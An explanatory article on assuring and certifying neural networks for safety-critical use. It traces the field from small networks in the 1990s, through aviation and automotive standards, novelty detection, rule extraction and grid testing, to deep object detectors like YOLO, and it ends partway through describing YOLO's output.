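# Safety assurance of shallow and deep neural networks, and what added layers change

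## What a hidden layer is and what certification asks for

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers through training, in which an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known correct answers for many examples and gradually changes the numbers to reduce the error. Safety assurance means collecting evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. In certification, an authority examines that evidence and accepts or rejects the system. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to assure and certify neural networks, at first small ones that read a handful of sensor values and later large ones that find people and vehicles in camera images.

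Between those two periods, networks gained layers and adjustable numbers, and people began using them for tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, that nobody can define completely in writing. Because these changes happened together, it is easy to blame depth for a difficulty that comes from size or the task.

### Layers and parameters

The units of a network sit in layers. The input layer holds the values that the network receives and the output layer holds its answer; a hidden layer is a set of units between the two. Each hidden unit multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, written σ. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, give for a network with *n* inputs, one hidden layer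 of *h* units and a single output is

$$f(x) = b^{(2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{h} w^{(2)}_{i}\,\sigma\Big(b^{(1)}_{i} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{(1)}_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

The weights *w* and biases *b* are the network's parameters. A network with 4 inputs, 10 hidden units and 1 output has 40 weights into the hidden layer, 10 hidden biases, 10 weights to the output and 1 output bias, for a total of 61 parameters. With *n* inputs and *h* hidden units, the total is *h*(*n* + 2) + 1.

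Older networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve for σ. Many later ones use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights 0.5, −1, 0 and 2 and a bias of −0.3, and receives the inputs 1, 0.2, 3 and 0.1. Its sum is 0.2, so it outputs 0.2. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.2 and the unit switches off, outputting zero. Without a nonlinear σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

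A deep network repeats the hidden-layer step, each layer working on the output of the one before. With *L* hidden layers it is a composition of functions:

$$f(x) = f_{L+1}\big(f_L(\cdots f_2(f_1(x))\cdots)\big), \qquad f_\ell(z) = \sigma(W_\ell z + b_\ell)$$

Here *W* stands for all the weights of a layer together, and the last function usually leaves out σ. Adding a second hidden layer of 10 units would raise the small network from 61 parameters to 171, while a single hidden layer of 28 units would give it 169. An engineer can therefore change either depth or size while keeping the other nearly constant.

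In practice they tend to move together. YOLO26, which the company Ultralytics released in January 2026, is a family of object detectors: networks that take an image and return boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Its five sizes run from 2.4 million to 55.7 million parameters, according to the developers' own paper, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *Ultralytics YOLO26*. One setting controls how often certain blocks repeat and two others control how wide the layers are, as Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, found by reading the source code. A comparison of the smallest model with the largest is thus not a clean test of depth. (A successor, YOLO27, appears in the documentation of Ultralytics only as an unreleased preview.)

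A layer count is harder to pin down than a parameter count. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) reports 207 layers and 62.73 million parameters for the largest YOLO26 model in its study of apple orchards. This version also traces the outline of each object, which adds parameters. The architecture diagram by Hidayatullah and Tubagus groups the same design into about two dozen numbered blocks and shows it ending in three parallel output branches, for small, medium and large objects. Because the branches are parallel, the longest path from pixel to box is shorter than 207 steps. Sapkota and Karkee found no consistent gain in accuracy from larger models on their fruit images.

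The inputs also differ in size. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds 1,228,800 numbers, while the small network takes four. If every hidden unit had its own weight for each of those 1,228,800 numbers, a single layer of 50 units would need more than 61 million parameters, more than the whole detector has. Detectors avoid this with convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the image and does the same calculation at every position.

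### No agreed line between shallow and deep

Researchers have not agreed on how many layers make a network deep. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, asked experts and got no conclusive answer. For his own survey, he decided only that problems of depth greater than 10 require "very deep" learning. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) also finds no consensus, but cites a usage in which "deep" means more than three hidden layers. Researchers also count layers differently. Bianchini and Scarselli call a network with one hidden layer a three-layer network because they include the input and output layers.

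By a convention that suits the safety literature, a network is shallow if it has one hidden layer and deep if it has several in sequence. The older papers use "shallow" more loosely, to include networks with two hidden layers. Modern detectors have dozens of hidden layers or more, so they are deep under either usage.

### What one hidden layer can already do

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function *g* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from *g* by less than ε at every point of the set. The original proofs covered S-shaped units, and later proofs also cover ReLU.

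So a shallow network can approximate any continuous function a deep one computes as closely as desired, though extra layers can reduce the number of units needed. The theorem puts no useful limit on how many units the single layer may need, and it does not establish whether training will find the right weights. It therefore gives a safety engineer little assurance that the network being tested is a good one, even though a good one exists.

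Bianchini and Scarselli tried to measure how many hidden units extra layers can save. They took the region of inputs that a network classifies as positive and added the number of separate pieces to the number of holes. A region shaped like the letter B has one piece and two holes, so its total is three. For a network with *n* inputs and *h* hidden units, the total grows at most like *h* to the power *n* with one hidden layer, which is polynomial in *h*, but can grow like 2 to the power *h* with many layers. With four inputs, and ignoring constants, the two expressions are equal at 16 hidden units. At 100 units, the first is a hundred million and the second has 31 digits.

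The result shows that deep networks with such intricate regions exist, but not that training produces them. The proofs cover only certain choices of σ, and the two researchers call their findings nonconclusive. The polynomial bound also has the number of inputs as its exponent, so for an image with 1.2 million inputs it exceeds the exponential bound until the network has roughly 30 million hidden units. The direction of the result still matters for assurance, because a region made of very many pieces is harder to sample with tests than a region made of a few, and depth allows a modest number of units to form such a region.

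### What certification asks of conventional software

Certification practice developed around programs that people write line by line. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must document what the system has to do, link the software's behaviour to those documents, and show by testing that it meets each requirement. They must also examine failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

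For aircraft, the main document is DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011. The American and European aviation authorities accept it as a way of showing compliance. Engineers start with the aircraft system requirements assigned to software, turn them into written high-level software requirements, and refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. Traceability is the documented link through this chain in both directions. It lets an assessor go from any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and from any piece of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there.

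Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and include both ordinary and abnormal inputs. After running the tests, they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal structure the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain something that no requirement calls for. Coverage analysis is especially good at exposing the last of these problems.

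Coverage criteria vary in strictness. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the code to evaluate to both true and false. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

As an invented example, an aircraft's ground spoilers (panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing) extend if the wheels carry weight and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic mode is armed. In the first test, the wheels carry weight, the lever is pulled and the automatic mode is off, so the spoilers extend. The second test removes only the weight, and the spoilers stay in, which shows that the weight condition affects the outcome. The third restores the weight and releases the lever, and the spoilers again stay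 in. The fourth changes only the automatic mode, arming it, and the spoilers extend. These four tests satisfy MC/DC, while an exhaustive check of the three conditions would take eight. For a decision with 20 conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 21 tests, compared with about a million for an exhaustive check.

How much of this work a project must do depends on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C defines five software levels, which engineers commonly call design assurance levels.

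| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: typically loss of the aircraft | MC/DC, plus the weaker forms | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Decision and statement | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher crew workload | Statement | 62 |
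| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | None | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

At the higher levels, people who did not develop an item must also carry out more of the checks on it.

The levels in DO-178C call for disciplined development and do not stand for failure rates. Aviation rules expect a catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually read as about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate that rate by running the software and waiting. The standard instead assumes that few serious errors will go undetected if every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement has a test.

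The standard for cars is ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It too calls for written requirements, traceability, tests and coverage, but it sets the level differently. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or no special level if ordinary quality management is enough. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. A hazard in the top class on all three ratings gets D, and a drop of one class in any single rating lowers it to C. For level D, the standard highly recommends MC/DC for testing individual software units.

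### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains why the system is safe, which a list of activities does not do by itself. The main claim might be that an emergency braking function is acceptably safe on motorways in daylight. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the function brakes in time for a stationary vehicle and that it does not brake for an empty road, until each can be supported directly by evidence such as a test report, an analysis or a proof. The safety case also records the assumptions, and a good one lets a reviewer see gaps in the evidence, such as a claim about icy roads that was tested only on dry ones.

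ISO 26262 requires a safety case. DO-178C lists objectives without requiring a safety case by that name, and it mostly leaves unwritten the argument that meeting them makes the software fit for its level. This works while everyone agrees on why the objectives matter, but the unwritten argument becomes a problem with a new kind of software. In 2021, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviewed whether the existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. Aviation and road authorities have since worked on rules for trained networks.

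### Behaviour that lies in numbers

In conventional software, a programmer reads a requirement and writes instructions to meet it. The trouble with a neural network is that its instructions are only the multiplications, additions and σ of the formulas above, which are the same whether the network steers a car or sorts fruit. The parameters determine which task it performs. Schmidhuber describes the weights as determining a network's "behavior or program".

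Engineers don't write those weights to meet a requirement. Training searches for values that give a small total error on the examples, in the hope, as Schmidhuber puts it, that the network will also do well on inputs it has not seen. The engineers express what they want through their choice of examples and of the error to minimise. This makes traceability fail at the level of individual weights. An assessor can trace the code that multiplies and adds to a requirement to multiply and add, but can't trace a weight of −0.83 between the third input and the seventh hidden unit to any particular requirement, because it contributes to almost every output. Code coverage is also less useful, because a few inputs can run every line of the code while revealing almost nothing about the weights.

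None of this depends on depth. The engineers of the 61-parameter network can print all its weights on one sheet of paper, but they cannot trace any single weight to a requirement it meets.

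## The safety case for small networks, 1990 to 2010

By the mid-1990s, companies had been selling neural network products for five to ten years (Paven, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, 1996), and the technology was moving into safety-related work. These networks usually had one or two hidden layers and took a modest number of measurements as input. Developers could often test them thoroughly but had much more trouble explaining to an assessor why the tests were enough.

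### Where small networks worked, and in what role

One early medical application was an alarm system for intensive care units, which a small British firm, Neural Solutions, developed to reduce false alarms. Tech Monitor described it along with an application that monitored machinery at Blyth Power Station, north of Newcastle. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarised a two-year investigation of process monitoring and control that involved the University of Newcastle, EDS and 24 international companies based in the UK. *Gas-turbine diagnostics using artificial neural-networks* (Joly, Ogaji and colleagues, 2004) applied networks to diagnosing the engines of the Royal Air Force's Tristar transport and refuelling aircraft.

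In all these applications the network monitors or diagnoses. Using it to control a machine is harder, because its output changes the machine's state, which then becomes the network's next input. A small error can go round this loop and grow into an oscillation. Engineers call a controller stable if this does not happen. *Stability and safety* (Sorin, Broussard and Roblin, 2001) lists the difficulty of verifying stability among the problems of neural control, but notes that many other adaptive controllers share it. *Neural network control of a gas turbine* (Nabney and Cressy, 1996) used networks as controllers, but on a simulated airliner engine. It needed several controllers because the system had to keep the engine's variables within safe regions as well as govern its thrust. Paven reported that in live systems engineers more often used a network as a model of the machine inside a conventional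 control scheme.

In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for safety at work, published Paulo Lisboa's review *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) of the University of York called it an extensive review of many areas of use. They also noted that the networks in these applications had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe enough for anything more. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, also recommended against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any but the lowest of its four safety levels.

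When a network is advisory, a person or a conventional system makes the final decision. This makes the safety case much easier, since it can rest on the clinician or operator and treat the network as a convenience. But an advisory network can still cause harm. If one in an intensive care unit classes a real alarm as false and suppresses it, the nurse never gets the chance to overrule the network. Calling a network advisory therefore supports a safety argument only if the person receiving the advice has enough other information, and enough time, to notice when it is wrong.

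### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

Lloyd's Register, a British company best known for certifying ships, also assesses safety-related software. It expected customers to start submitting systems that contained neural networks. According to Paven's thesis, the company hoped to gain an advantage over its competitors by being the first able to assess such systems, but worried that it could be liable if a certified system failed in conditions that its certificate covered. It therefore paid for a project with the Neural Computing Research Group at Aston University in Birmingham, planned to last three years.

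*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) presented the results of the first phase at a conference on computer safety in York. The researchers compared training software to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Training software is an ordinary, fairly small program, so assessors can certify it in the usual way. The trained parameters correspond to the machine code, and people find them much harder to interpret than source code. The researchers concluded that trained networks have to be assessed statistically. They saw this as a possible advantage because safety cases typically set a limit on the probability of failure.

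The comparison with a compiler fails in one respect, because training starts from examples rather than from a program that a person wrote to meet requirements. The guidelines therefore treated the data as part of the program. Developers had to keep the data under the same control as other project documents and record the random starting values of each training run, so that somebody else could repeat it. Assessors then had to check both that the developers had worked in a controlled and planned way and that the finished network had passed its tests and met its specification, since neither check was sufficient alone.

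Much of the detail in the guidelines covered steps with no real equivalent in conventional software. Collecting and preparing the data could take up to 40 per cent of the development time. Developers had to train simple models as benchmarks before more complex ones, and repeat the training from several random starting points, because training can settle on a poor set of weights when a better one exists. The guidelines did not prescribe particular techniques. Nabney and colleagues admitted that few objective tests existed for some questions, such as whether the data were representative, and assessors had to rely on rules of thumb.

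The guidelines covered standard networks, built from weighted sums, and radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit responds to how close the input is to a stored centre. The project estimated that these two types accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling and control. The guidelines excluded recurrent networks, which feed some of their own values back in as inputs, and networks used directly as controllers.

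### What the assessors found in two real systems

The project tried the guidelines on two applications, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. One was Questar, a sleep monitor that Oxford University and Oxford Instruments had developed and that clinicians already used as a diagnostic aid. It read the electrical activity of a patient's brain and scored wakefulness once per second on a scale from −1 to 1. A clinician scoring by hand worked in 30-second steps and needed about an hour for one night's recording, while Questar took ten seconds.

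The assessors praised the testing. The developers had compared the network with hand analysis on 7,200 test samples, run diagnostic tests under clinical conditions and checked the results against a second expert. They had also searched systematically for the best size of network. But they had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had never asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be. Nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results. The developers knew that the network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, but the working system had no monitor for such data. The error bars they had given the outputs (ranges meant to express how uncertain each output is) proved unreliable on new data.

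The other application was a prototype engine management system for cars, which Aston itself was developing with a manufacturer. Away from idle speed, such a system looks up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables indexed by load, speed, temperature and other variables. Engineers fill the tables by running an engine and adjusting it by hand. Each variable typically has 16 bands, so a table with two variables has 256 cells and one with four has 65,536. Experiments fill only a small part of a large table, so the system interpolates between the measured values, which produces kinks in the control surface. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a neural network.

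The assessors found that the developers had listed their main objectives without ranking them. The ranking matters because training reduces a single error figure, so somebody has to decide before training starts how much fuel economy is worth a given amount of pollution. Notes from the early data analysis were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had difficulty tracing design features back to the specification. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that the measurement noise followed a bell curve of constant width.

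Nabney and colleagues argued from these two cases that assessors could verify a well-developed and properly tested network about as effectively as conventional software. The evidence for this is modest, because one system gave advice, the other was an early prototype, and the group that wrote the guidelines was also developing one of the two systems. Still, most of the faults the assessors found were ordinary engineering faults that good discipline can correct, such as late targets and thin documentation. Better paperwork would not have fixed the missing monitor or the unreliable error bars, which concern what the network does with inputs unlike its training data.

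### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Kurd and Kelly thought this approach left out the most important part. They counted the Aston work among methods that help with uncertain outputs but still treat the network as a black box. An assessor cannot learn from the overall error on a test set which hazards exist or why the network avoids them. For a highly critical role, they wanted arguments from analysis as well as from tests, giving assurance comparable to that of conventional software.

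Researchers in this period set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to establish. Their argument is a tree with the claim "the neural network is acceptably safe for this function in this context" at the top and four criteria beneath it. The tree also includes assumptions, one of which is that engineers use a network only where conventional software cannot provide the same benefit.

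**The function is correctly mapped.** The network must map inputs to outputs as the intended function requires. It may cover only part of that function, which Kurd and Kelly considered more realistic, as long as the engineers have identified and dealt with all the hazards of that part. Kurd and Kelly did not accept observation of the outputs alone as sufficient evidence of a correct mapping, and also required analysis of how the units and weights produce those outputs.

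The criterion "behaviour is predictable and repeatable" is mainly about learning. Some engineers wanted networks to keep training after installation, for example to adjust to an engine as it wears. A network that adjusts its weights to fit new examples can lose what it learned from old ones, so an output that was safe may become unsafe. To meet the criterion, a correct response must stay correct while the network learns. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the weights before installation, but the network can then no longer adapt.

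**Faulty inputs are tolerated.** Kurd and Kelly defined a faulty input as one outside the set that the specification covers. The network must either detect and suppress such inputs or keep its output and weights in a safe state. They made this criterion optional because it depends on the application. For example, another component may already guarantee valid inputs.

**No hazardous outputs are produced.** The output must stay outside the dangerous range even if the input is wrong. Engineers can often achieve this with a simple external monitor that limits or blocks the output, which they can build without understanding the network's weights.

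Some of the criteria are much harder to meet than others. An output monitor is ordinary software that an assessor can certify by the usual methods, but it works only if somebody can state in advance which outputs are dangerous. That may be possible for fuel flow. A monitor doesn't help much with Questar, where "awake" and "asleep" are both permissible answers and the harm comes from giving the wrong one. The safety case for such systems depends almost entirely on the correctness of the mapping, where Kurd and Kelly had the least to offer. They left the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

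### Why one hidden layer was already a black box

They attributed this difficulty to the way ordinary networks "scatter their functional behaviour around its weights in incomprehensible fashion". This hinders repair as well as traceability. Suppose the 61-parameter network estimates the temperature of a turbine blade, and its estimates are too low at high speed. The network has no separate part for high speed that could be corrected, and changing any one weight also alters the estimates at other speeds.

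Shallow networks were therefore black boxes too. But the small networks of the time had few inputs and units, and researchers found several ways to take advantage of that.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can at least detect when a network's inputs differ substantially from its training data. Christopher Bishop proposed a way to do this in the 1994 paper *Novelty detection and neural network validation*, using oil flow monitoring in pipelines as his example.

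The reason for doing so lies in what training reduces. Let *m*(*x*) be the average correct answer for an input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the density of the training data, meaning how thickly the examples lie around *x*. With a very large training set and the usual squared error, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\int \big(f(x) - m(x)\big)^2\, p(x)\, dx$$

Each mistake adds to the total error in proportion to *p*(*x*). Training therefore tends to remove mistakes where examples are plentiful, but the network can be badly wrong where there are almost none and hardly increase the total. This makes a low error on the training data evidence about the well-covered regions and almost no evidence about the rest.

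Bishop's method pairs the network with a model of the input density *p*(*x*). The system computes this density at each new input and, if it falls below a threshold, warns the operator or ignores the network's output.

This catches cases that a separate range check on each input would miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network reads engine speed and load, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If their joint distribution is a bell curve, its density at speed *a* and load *b*, relative to the peak, is

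$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2 - 1.8\,ab + b^2}{2 \times 0.19}\right)$$

With both inputs at 1.5, the result is about 0.31. With speed at 1.5 and load at −1.5, it is about 0.00000000017, nearly two billion times smaller. Each value is normal by itself, but the training data almost never contained the combination. Nabney and colleagues redefined interpolation and extrapolation by data density. A network interpolates where the data are dense and extrapolates where they are sparse, even if the sparse region lies in the middle of the data. They wanted safety-critical systems to monitor novelty in operation, which would also reveal whether the process that generated the data had changed since training.

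This approach depends on the density model. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997), the thesis from the second year of the Aston project, compared the options. A single bell curve needs only an average and a spread, which are easy to compute, but real data may have a quite different shape. A histogram assumes no shape, but needs enough data to fill its boxes. With ten boxes per input, four inputs give 10,000 boxes and ten inputs give ten billion. Kernel methods add up small bumps, one placed on each data point, and they also get worse as the number of inputs rises. Fischer paid most attention to mixture models, which add up far fewer bumps, and the developer chooses how many.

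A novelty detector supports the criterion on faulty inputs but gives little support to the one on correct mapping, because a network can also be wrong on a familiar input. Its threshold is a compromise, since a strict one rejects many inputs that the network would have handled well. When a network has few input variables, an engineer can estimate the density of the training inputs reasonably well and check the estimate against more data. Researchers later applied the idea to deep networks and camera images, where the density is much harder to model.

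### Reading rules out of units and weights

Other researchers tried to translate trained networks into a form that people could read. In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle, at Queensland University of Technology, surveyed ways of extracting if-then rules. They distinguished decompositional methods, which work from the individual units and weights, from pedagogical methods, which treat the network as a closed box and infer rules from its outputs. Kurd and Kelly wanted decompositional methods for their first criterion, because pedagogical methods don't show the assessor how the network works internally.

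The decompositional method is easy to follow for one unit. Suppose a hidden unit has three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, with weights of 3, 3 and 2 and a bias of −4, and is on when its sum is positive. With only A present, the sum is −1 and the unit is off. A and B together give 2, A and C or B and C give 1, and all three give 4, so in each of these cases the unit is on. The unit therefore implements the rule "at least two of A, B and C". An engineer can compare that rule with what is known about the process and check it for hazards.

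The amount of work depends on how many inputs each unit has. If all the inputs in the 61-parameter network were yes-or-no, each hidden unit would have 16 combinations to check, or 160 for the whole layer. The output unit, with ten hidden units as inputs, would have 1,024. A computer can check all of these almost instantly. A unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, so the extraction program has to take shortcuts.

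Real networks match this description only roughly. Most inputs are continuous measurements, which the engineer must first cut into bands such as "low" and "high". An S-shaped hidden unit can also be partly on, and a rule that counts it as simply on or off will sometimes give a different answer from the network's. Andrews and his colleagues used the word fidelity for how closely the rules reproduce the network. Fidelity matters for certification because an assessor who approves the extracted rules has approved an approximation, while the aircraft or engine runs the original network. Either the rules must match the network exactly, or someone must bound the difference, which is itself a verification problem.

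### SCANN, a network confined by fuzzy rules

Rules would be easier to extract if the network contained them from the start. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, built the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN) on an existing design that combines a network with fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule can apply partly. An engine at 85 per cent speed might count as "medium" to degree 0.25 and "high" to degree 0.75, and the output is then a weighted average of the two rules' outputs.

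In a simplified example of how such a design can restrain learning, one rule sets the inlet guide vane, which directs air into the compressor, at 10 degrees for medium speed, and another sets it at 20 degrees for high speed. At 85 per cent speed the network gives these rules weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so it sets the vane at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5 degrees. The engineers allow learning to move the first value only between 8 and 12 degrees and the second only between 18 and 22. Whatever the network learns, its output at 85 per cent speed must then lie between 15.5 and 19.5 degrees, the weighted averages of the lowest and highest allowed values, so nobody needs to test every possible outcome of the learning. These limits directly address the criterion on repeatable behaviour, and the named rules help with the one on correct mapping.

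In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied SCANN to the control of an aircraft's gas turbine engine. One of the engine's main hazards is surge, in which violent pulsations of air run through it and can reduce its thrust or destroy it. Engineers therefore keep the engine a certain distance, the surge margin, from the conditions in which surge begins. An adaptive controller could adjust as the engine wears. Kurd and Kelly took SCANN through a full development and safety process and reported benefits in safety and cost efficiency. Their results came from a simulation tool and a model of an engine, so they support the design but don't show how it would behave in a real engine.

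A few years later, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, acknowledged that safety engineers cannot practically determine such bounds for controllers with several inputs. The number of rules is probably part of the reason. With five bands per input, a controller with one input needs five rules, but a controller with four needs up to 625, and each rule needs bounds that somebody can justify. The controllers for vane, fuel and nozzle also affect one another, so engineers cannot set the bounds of one while ignoring the rest.

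The right bounds also depend on the situation. The paper's example objectives include a surge margin of 6.6 per cent in normal flight, but only 1 per cent when the pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. Bounds fixed before installation will be wrong for one of these situations. Kurd and colleagues proposed a system that would assess the risks during flight and reset the bounds accordingly. This would have removed much of SCANN's appeal to an assessor, because the safety argument would then depend on an accurate model of the engine and correct real-time predictions.

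### Checking a grid of points

The last method seeks a guarantee through testing, using an ordinary network with no fuzzy rules. Radoslaw Zakrzewski developed it in the early 2000s, partly with Hull and Ward, for networks in safety-critical systems. Testing normally leaves open what happens between the tested points, but an engineer who knows how steeply the network's output can change can calculate limits on the output there too.

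Let *K* be a slope bound, meaning that if no input changes by more than some amount *d*, the output changes by at most *Kd*. The distance between two inputs is then the largest difference in any single coordinate. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, divide each axis into equal cells of width *h*, and test the network at the centre of every cell. Any possible input lies within *h*/2 of a tested point in each coordinate, so the output there differs from a tested output by at most

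$$\frac{K h}{2}$$

For a network with one hidden layer, anyone can compute a value for *K* from the weights. If no input changes by more than *d*, the sum inside hidden unit *i* changes by at most *d* times the total size of its incoming weights. The function σ multiplies this by at most its own steepest slope *s*, and the output weight multiplies it again. Adding up the hidden units gives

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{h_1} \big|w^{(2)}_i\big|\; s \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|w^{(1)}_{ij}\big|$$

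where *h*₁ is the number of hidden units. Suppose that the network with 4 inputs and 10 hidden units uses the logistic S-curve, whose steepest slope is 1/4, and that its hidden-layer weights all have size 0.5 and its output weights all have size 0.4. Then *K* = 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 × (4 × 0.5) = 2. With 100 points per axis, *h* is 0.01 and *Kh*/2 is also 0.01. If the output must never exceed 0.90 and no tested point gives more than 0.89, the engineer has proved the requirement for every input in the range.

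The same reasoning works for accuracy if there is a reference, such as an existing look-up table. The slope bound must then cover the difference between the network and the reference, and the sum of their separate slope bounds is sufficient. If the largest difference at any tested point is 0.01 and *Kh*/2 is also 0.01, the network differs from the reference by at most 0.02 everywhere.

At 100 points per axis, a network with *n* inputs needs 100 to the power *n* tests, so each added input multiplies the number of tests by 100. The times here assume a million tests per second.

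| Inputs | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | A hundredth of a second |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | About 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | About 317 years |
| 307,200 (a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels) | 10^614,400 | No computer could finish |

The hidden layers do not appear anywhere in this count. A network with a single hidden layer that read the whole image would need the same 10^614,400 tests as one with fifty, and a deep network with two inputs would need only 10,000. Depth matters in another place. To keep *Kh*/2 below a tolerance ε, the engineer needs about *K*/(2ε) points per axis, and so about

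$$\left(\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

tests altogether. Extra layers can make *K* larger, or make it harder to find a value that is not far too cautious. For four inputs, doubling *K* means 16 times as many tests, which is a nuisance but still possible. For the image, even two points per axis would mean a number of tests with more than 92,000 digits. The number of inputs sits in the exponent, and this puts the method out of reach long before anyone asks how many layers the network has.

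Random sampling avoids the exponential growth in tests, because the number of random tests needed for a given statistical confidence does not depend on the number of input variables. The result is weaker, however, since sampling only limits the fraction of inputs on which the network fails and can miss a small dangerous region. Researchers also later wrote programs that prove properties of small networks without testing a grid of points.

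Almost all of those 10^614,400 grid points for images are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record. To test only real scenes and still offer a guarantee, an engineer would need an exact description of which images are real scenes, and nobody has one. For an engine, by contrast, four ranges on a data sheet can describe all permissible inputs.

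## Deep networks take over object detection, 2012 to 2020

Engineers built pedestrian detectors for camera images well before deep networks took over. Then, as now, they had no exact description of which images show a pedestrian, but they had designed most of the steps between the pixels and the answer and could review them one at a time. Deep networks replaced those steps with learned ones.

### From designed features to learned ones

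*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, 2005) describes one of the best-known older detectors. The detector slides a 64-by-128-pixel window across the image at several scales and decides at each position whether the window contains a person. At every pixel, it measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the window into 8-by-8-pixel cells and adds up the changes in each cell, sorted into nine directions. Evening out the contrast between neighbouring cells produces 3,780 numbers, called features. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and reports a person if the sum is above a threshold.

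Training sets only the classifier's weights, and people can interpret each one, such as how much near-vertical edges count where a left shoulder would be. Dalal and Triggs also studied how each stage affected the results, and found that the detector needed fine steps in direction but fairly coarse ones in position. An assessor who asked why the cells were 8 pixels wide could therefore get an answer from an experiment.

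In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, won the leading image classification competition by a wide margin. The review *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) explains that faster computers and better learning algorithms had made networks with more layers practical, and that these networks could take images as input without manual feature extraction.

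Object detection soon followed with R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues described in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). An ordinary algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. A deep network converts each region into 4,096 features, and a linear classifier for each class scores them. This last step resembles that of Dalal and Triggs, but the network learns its features in training, and nobody can say in advance what any of them measures.

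YOLO, presented at a conference in 2016, also removed the separate proposal step. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes a single network that processes the whole image once and outputs all the boxes and class probabilities, so engineers can train the entire pipeline directly on detection performance. The basic model processed 45 images per second. It placed boxes less accurately than the best detectors of the time but produced fewer false detections on background. However, an assessor had fewer intermediate results to inspect, because YOLO produced no list of proposed regions or separate table of features.

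### How a detector turns pixels into boxes

The original YOLO is simpler than its successors, and its calculation is easy to follow.

1. The program resizes the camera image to 448 by 448 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, this makes 602,112 numbers.
2. The numbers pass through 24 convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of what earlier ones have found.
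3. The last layer outputs 30 numbers for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid laid over the image, 1,470 in all. Ten of the 30 describe two possible boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence score. The other 20 are probabilities for 20 classes, such as person or car.
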